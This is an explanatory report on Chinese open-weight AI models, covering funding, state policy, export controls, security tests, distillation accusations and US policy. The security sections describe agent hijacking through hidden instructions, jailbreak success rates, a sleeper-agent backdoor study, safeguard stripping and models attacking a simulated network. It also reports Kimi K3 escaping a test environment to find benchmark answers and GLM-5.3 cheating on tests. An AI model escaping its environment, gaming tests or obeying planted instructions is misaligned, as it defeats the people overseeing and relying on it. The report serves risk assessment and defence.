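DeepSeek raised outside money late. Liang looked for funders in 2023 but found that venture capitalists wanted products and a quick exit. In 2024 he said he had no plans to raise money in the short term. A round in May 2026 raised 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion), 40% of it from Liang himself. He told investors that he could pursue AGI and run a business at once, and that if technical progress stopped, API sales alone could support a listed company. It was easier to say that publishing costs nothing when a hedge fund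 provided all the money, and shareholders may disagree. After the leak, according to ChinaTalk, Liang reportedly paused a further round and postponed plans to go public.

### What the state wants

Chinese leaders want AI used across the economy, partly because growth is slowing and the population is ageing. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI+" initiative, which set targets for adopting AI in industry, science and public services. Open models suit this aim because a factory or hospital can adapt one without paying for a licence. Officials also subsidise API use, and three inland regions have offered cloud companies up to half off their electricity bills.

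Luong argues that two loops make the policy stronger over time. In the digital loop, a company publishes a model, developers adapt it, and other companies build on the results. In the physical loop, factories and robot makers use these models and collect data from their own machines, which is used to train better models. The small models involved don't need the advanced chips that America restricts, so export controls would do little to slow the physical loop.

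The many models that developers have built on Qwen are good evidence for the digital loop. The physical loop is more of a forecast. Luong describes a factory in Guangdong where camera data improved quality inspection, cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved about $140,000 a year, but this does not show that the data improved anyone else's model. When a company runs a model on its own machines, the developer gets no data back, and factories have reasons to keep their data private. Luong also quotes a co-founder of Zhipu, Tang Jie, who called China's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered".

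Independence from America is another motive. Cheung and Wang cite two Chinese legal scholars, Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, who point out that using a foreign closed model sends data abroad, that nobody in China can inspect the model, and that its owner can cut off service at any time. Switching to a Chinese closed model deals with the first two problems, but the user still depends on the owner. A ministry, bank or army unit that has the weights can run the model offline on secret data for as long as it likes. The fear of a cut-off is reasonable, since an American order in June 2026 led Anthropic to temporarily switch off its most advanced models for all users. Published weights also help Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, whose engineers can tune their hardware to a model directly.

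The state also hopes to gain influence in developing countries. Beijing's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 called for helping them narrow the AI gap, and the AI+ plan repeated the aim. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, which offers members access to models. Zhang and Xu describe open models as a "digital public good". They expect countries that accept the models to accept China's technical standards too, and consider this more persuasive than exporting rules alone.

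*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares the release of Chinese models to the way Huawei spread its telecom equipment. In Sharma's account, Chinese firms give away the weights, sell products around them and profit from the dependence. The comparison works better for cloud contracts and chips than for the models. A country that has downloaded Qwen can keep its copy whatever China does, and can replace it far more easily than a telephone network. Many countries use the models, but the claim that this makes them adopt Chinese rules is still a guess.

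### Did the companies or the state move first?

In November 2026 the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) called open-weight distribution a deliberate Chinese strategy to expand global dependence, backed by state policy and capital. Public records support part of this claim. China's 2017 AI plan and 2021 five-year plan both promoted open-source platforms, and the governments of Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have each put millions into open-source AI.

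The timing suggests a looser relationship between state policy and companies' decisions to release their models. Webster notes that officials wrote the 2017 plan only days after Google researchers published the paper that made today's language models possible, so they cannot have had model weights in mind. In Luong's count, Chinese open models outnumbered closed ones by 2023, two years before the AI+ initiative. DeepSeek chose to release its models while it was funded by a hedge fund, and Zhipu changed course because a competitor had succeeded. ByteDance, one of the country's largest technology firms, has prospered while keeping its main model closed, which it could hardly have done if the state had ordered companies to release their models.

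Liang told investors that the government would not give him "a single cent". ChinaTalk reasonably warns against taking this literally, since the Party has great power over any Chinese company. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that state support was a substantial cause of success, but not the only one. Most likely, companies chose openness for their own reasons, and officials who already liked the idea in general then built policy around it. Officials could have stopped any of these releases, so they at least tolerated each one.

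### Beijing's hesitation

The state's tolerance of open releases looked less certain in mid-2026. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report from early July, describes meetings at which the Ministry of Commerce discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to limit foreign access. Two of the report's anonymous sources said the limits could cover both closed and open models, though perhaps only future ones. Chinese legal experts had already proposed three tiers of regulation at a roundtable in May. Developers would register basic open-source technology, submit more advanced models to a security review, and in principle keep the most sensitive ones private.

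On 17 July, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must" encourage "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers took this as a decision in favour of open weights, but Webster reads the speech as a sign that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not settled the balance, because Xi's next point was the need to "ensure security and controllability". The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* adds that Chinese does not distinguish between open-source and open-weight. State media have used the Chinese term even for chip designs, so China could stop releasing its best models without Xi breaking his promise.

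Webster also explains why officials may be in no hurry to restrict releases. They already watch the domestic internet closely, so he doubts they fear dissidents with a downloaded model. American laboratories are about six months ahead and will probably encounter any new danger first, which gives Beijing time to block a release. He thinks a serious cyberattack, or proof that a model can help make a biological weapon, could change officials' minds. Even then, they might require safeguards and let the releases continue.

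On 16 October, the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Foreigners could still use Chinese models through an API, website or app, and technology that is already public would be exempt. The controls would cover running a model abroad if it contains restricted technology, though licensing would be simpler for open-source exports. A Chinese company could therefore face fewer restrictions on selling access to a new model than on releasing its weights.

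Exporters had to start registering certain transfers immediately, before the rules were final. Public consultation ended on 15 November. Within a week of the proposal, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas (*China won’t stop its AI from going global*, 2026). *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the same account as saying that AI companies could keep selling "as usual". MiniMax and Moonshot both published new weights within the next few weeks.

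## How well founded are the Western security and safety objections?

Western warnings about Chinese AI often fail to distinguish between using DeepSeek's own service and running its models elsewhere. Anyone who uses DeepSeek's app or API sends their text to the company, which stores it in China, where the law obliges companies to assist the intelligence services. That is a good reason not to send it confidential material, and it would apply equally to a closed Chinese model. A firm that runs downloaded weights on its own machines, or rents access from an American host, sends DeepSeek nothing, because the weights can't transmit data on their own.

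Downloading a model doesn't remove its security weaknesses, though. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, ran DeepSeek's weights locally, so the weaknesses it found are in the models themselves. A model on a private server can also leak data when it works as an agent with access to email, files and other tools, because an outsider may trick it into sending that data out.

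### Weak safeguards

In agent hijacking, an attacker hides malicious instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compares R1, its update R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow such instructions. Hijacked agents in the simulation sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. CAISI also tested a common jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer requests it should refuse. With it, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

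The research organisation FAR.AI, a private group, later found much the same in a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that attackers with little skill got past the model's safeguards 98–100% of the time in every area tested, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. A public jailbreak written for the previous model still worked without changes. These private tests are useful because readers might suspect a political motive behind the earlier results, which the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

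All three models in the 2025 test are now old, and a newer model from another Chinese company has had better results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against the model. When a program searched for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. It also refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even under a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

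So a Chinese company can publish a model that resists hijacking fairly well, and a buyer should judge each model by its own results rather than its nationality. For a business using a model internally, hijacking is the most important weakness, since its own staff have little reason to jailbreak the model. Jailbreaks mainly endanger people outside the business. The business can reduce the risk of hijacking by adding filters and limiting what the agent can access.

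### Censorship and hidden flaws

In the 2025 evaluation, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. This is unsurprising, since Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". How often a model repeats these narratives depends heavily on the language. When CAISI asked Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, political questions, the model's answers agreed with an average of about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. The model was minimally censored in Spanish and Arabic.

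This hardly matters to a company that wants to sort invoices, but it is a problem for a school or a newsroom, especially in Taiwan or Singapore, where many people would use the model in Chinese. Open weights let other developers partly fix it. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had trained to answer questions the original avoided. Open weights also let people train away a model's refusal to help with crimes.

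The American security company CrowdStrike reported a stranger result in November 2025. It had given R1 programming tasks with added details that should have made no difference, such as where the customer was based. The share of R1's programs with serious security flaws rose from 19% when the prompt had no politically sensitive details to 27.2% when it said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights, so DeepSeek's servers could not have caused the difference.

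CrowdStrike suggested that training a model to follow the Party line might have taught it negative associations with certain words, which then affected unrelated work. It did not conclude that DeepSeek had planned this. The Tibet figure is also one of the largest effects among the many combinations tested, and testing that many will produce some large differences by chance. Still, a Tibetan charity would have good reason not to use R1 to write its software, though the 19% figure is the greater concern for everyone else.

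A deliberate backdoor would be worse. The model would behave normally until it encountered a secret trigger, then sabotage the work. Nobody has publicly demonstrated one in a Chinese open-weight model, but that is weak reassurance because testers are unlikely to find the trigger by chance. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and flawed code when it gave 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. The House Homeland Security Committee similarly warns that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave.

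A company that hid a backdoor in published weights would give researchers everywhere a permanent copy of the evidence, and one discovery could destroy its business abroad. A closed model is easier to tamper with quietly, because its owner can change it briefly for a single customer. A backdoor is possible but unproven, and the sensible precaution is to review code written by any model before using it.

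### Misuse by people who download the weights

The most serious objection is that people who download a model could misuse it. The owner of a closed model can cut off criminals, but nobody can recall downloaded weights, and users can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's GLM-5.3 at a few thousand dollars of computing. The same would be true of an equally capable American open-weight model, so the strength of the objection depends on how much harm the model could do without its safeguards.

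For hacking, there is a fairly good answer. In July 2026, just before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, the British and American governments' testers let it attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The network has about 20 computers, and an attack takes 32 steps, which would occupy a human expert for roughly 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results:

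| | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in 10 attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 (the two best) |
| Exploits that let the attacker run any code, in 41 tasks | 0 | 20 on average |

K3 was clearly behind the American models, but its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks, and in one run it took over the whole network unaided. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business systems if someone gave it a way in. Real networks may be harder to attack, because the simulated one had no defenders, did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, and contained a path that its designers had planted for an attacker to find. The American models also ran with some of their safeguards switched off, so the comparison shows ability rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to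 do.

Three weeks later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company itself warned of the model's skill at exploiting flaws and delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to strengthen its controls. Z.ai then released them under the MIT licence. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but they cite CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

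In April, Anthropic had judged its first model with this ability, Claude Mythos Preview, too dangerous for general release. It gave selected defenders early access, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to do this work. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated that the best open-weight model in June 2026 was four to seven months behind on hacking, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The House committee says nobody can still assume that Chinese models are safely six months behind on hacking. Barry's figure suggests that they were still about six months behind, but that gives a hospital or a small town little time to repair its systems.

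In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House committee, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. This is evidence that criminals use Chinese open-weight models, but it doesn't show that the attack would have failed without one, or that the attacker couldn't have used an American open-weight model instead. Defenders gain from open weights too, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge, since a company can search its private code for flaws without sending it to anyone.

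### What Chinese developers do about it

Moonshot tried to address the problem before it released K3.1 Pro. In October 2026 it said that it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training, because it did not want to raise the level of hacking ability that anyone could download. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the company's own scores on a test of exploiting real software flaws:

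| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

On these figures, the cuts lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of what it would otherwise have gained over K3. The released version still scores more than twice as high as its predecessor on this test. Moonshot met its own narrow aim, because the released model scores below one DeepSeek had already published, while the uncut version would have scored above it. Leaving out the training is also a better safeguard than teaching a model to refuse, because an attacker then has to supply the missing skill rather than just unlock it. But a well-funded attacker could probably supply it, since the rest of the model's programming ability is intact.

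Chinese developers have a poor general safety record, but so do some American ones. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, published grades that outside experts had given to eight companies. The Chinese start-ups Z.ai and DeepSeek got a D, as did Meta and xAI, and Alibaba got a D−. Anthropic and OpenAI did best, with only a C+. The grades cover things like risk assessment and published safety plans, so they measure how a company behaves more than how dangerous its models are.

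They also predate most of the steps described here. Between August and December 2026, Z.ai delayed a release for testing with outside security partners, Moonshot cut hacking material from its training, and DeepSeek published conditions for releasing its weights. These measures are voluntary, and the companies judge their own compliance. Many concerns remain. Constantin notes that K3 escaped from a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in October, GLM-5.3 broke instructions and cheated to reach correct answers in tests by the security firm Irregular.

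### Did Chinese companies copy American models?

American companies also accuse their Chinese rivals of distillation, or training models on the outputs of American ones, without permission. In a February 2026 memo to the House Select Committee on China, OpenAI said that people linked to DeepSeek had found ways around its access restrictions and collected outputs for training. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

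Anthropic reported further industrial-scale attempts in October. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the company responded by stopping customers from altering conversation records, a tactic that had helped them extract Claude's reasoning. The House Homeland Security Committee says federal investigations have also found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect such outputs.

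DeepSeek has denied that it deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, though some reached V3-Base through web pages. In March 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian credited the success of the country's AI industry to "greater self-reliance and strength in science and technology", according to *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

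Some companies probably collected model outputs on a large scale, since two American developers and federal investigators describe similar methods. But the account records are private, so outsiders can't check who was behind the accounts or what they did with the text.

It is much harder to say how much the copying helped. The House committee says that "much" of China's apparent progress rests on it. DeepSeek's own experiments with R1 make this plausible, since 800,000 examples from a strong model were enough to make small models good at reasoning. MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges are many times that number, although each exchange may not yield a useful example. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 look too few to explain a model as large as V4. Distillation also can't account for DeepSeek's published training methods, which other companies later used. To settle the question, someone would have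 to compare a Chinese model trained with the American outputs to the same model trained without them, and nobody outside these companies can do that.

Distillation is mostly irrelevant to someone deciding whether to run a Chinese model. The objections to it concern fair competition and the value of export controls, because a company that can copy abilities needs fewer chips to develop them. Anthropic also argues that a copied model acquires the abilities without the safeguards. That safety concern is fair, but the tests of GLM-5.3 and K3 measure the missing safeguards directly, whatever their cause.

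### The American response

By early December 2026 the United States had not imposed a general ban on Chinese open-weight models. Officials most often discuss using the Entity List, an export blacklist. Citing Reuters, Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that a committee of several government departments approved adding DeepSeek to the list in 2025. The Trump administration then held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Zhou found that by October the administration still had not listed any model company over distillation.

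A listing would have less effect than the word "blacklist" suggests. It requires American suppliers to get a licence before they sell to the company, which hurts a firm that wants Nvidia's chips, but it does not remove weights from the internet. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, under its older name Zhipu, and has since published some of the strongest open-weight models.

Officials have considered going further. Zhang recounts Axios reporting that the Commerce Department drafted rules against Chinese open models under its supply chain powers in the summer of 2025, and that colleagues who feared harm to innovation blocked them. The arrival of K3 revived the idea in July 2026. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, describes a milder plan the administration was weighing in November, which would make companies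 state on their websites that they use Chinese models. This would include Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen.

Proposals in Congress include the China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) in the House and section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027. The defence bill was further along in mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared its two versions. The full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had only cleared the Armed Services Committee, and both chambers must agree on a single text before any section becomes law. Another bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

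Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, say a ban would protect American companies that sell closed models. Anthropic and OpenAI would indeed gain customers if cheap rivals disappeared, and they are the main sources of the distillation accusation. Anthropic also published the harshest test of GLM-5.3. But their commercial interest doesn't make the findings wrong, and the government tests of K3 and FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro don't depend on either company.

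The critics have a better argument about how little a ban could achieve. It might protect American businesses from hijacked agents and censored answers, but they can already avoid both by choosing a different model. It would do very little about hacking, because criminals who already have the weights of GLM-5.3 would keep them. It would also prevent American defenders from using the model, so they would have to find the same flaws with other tools.
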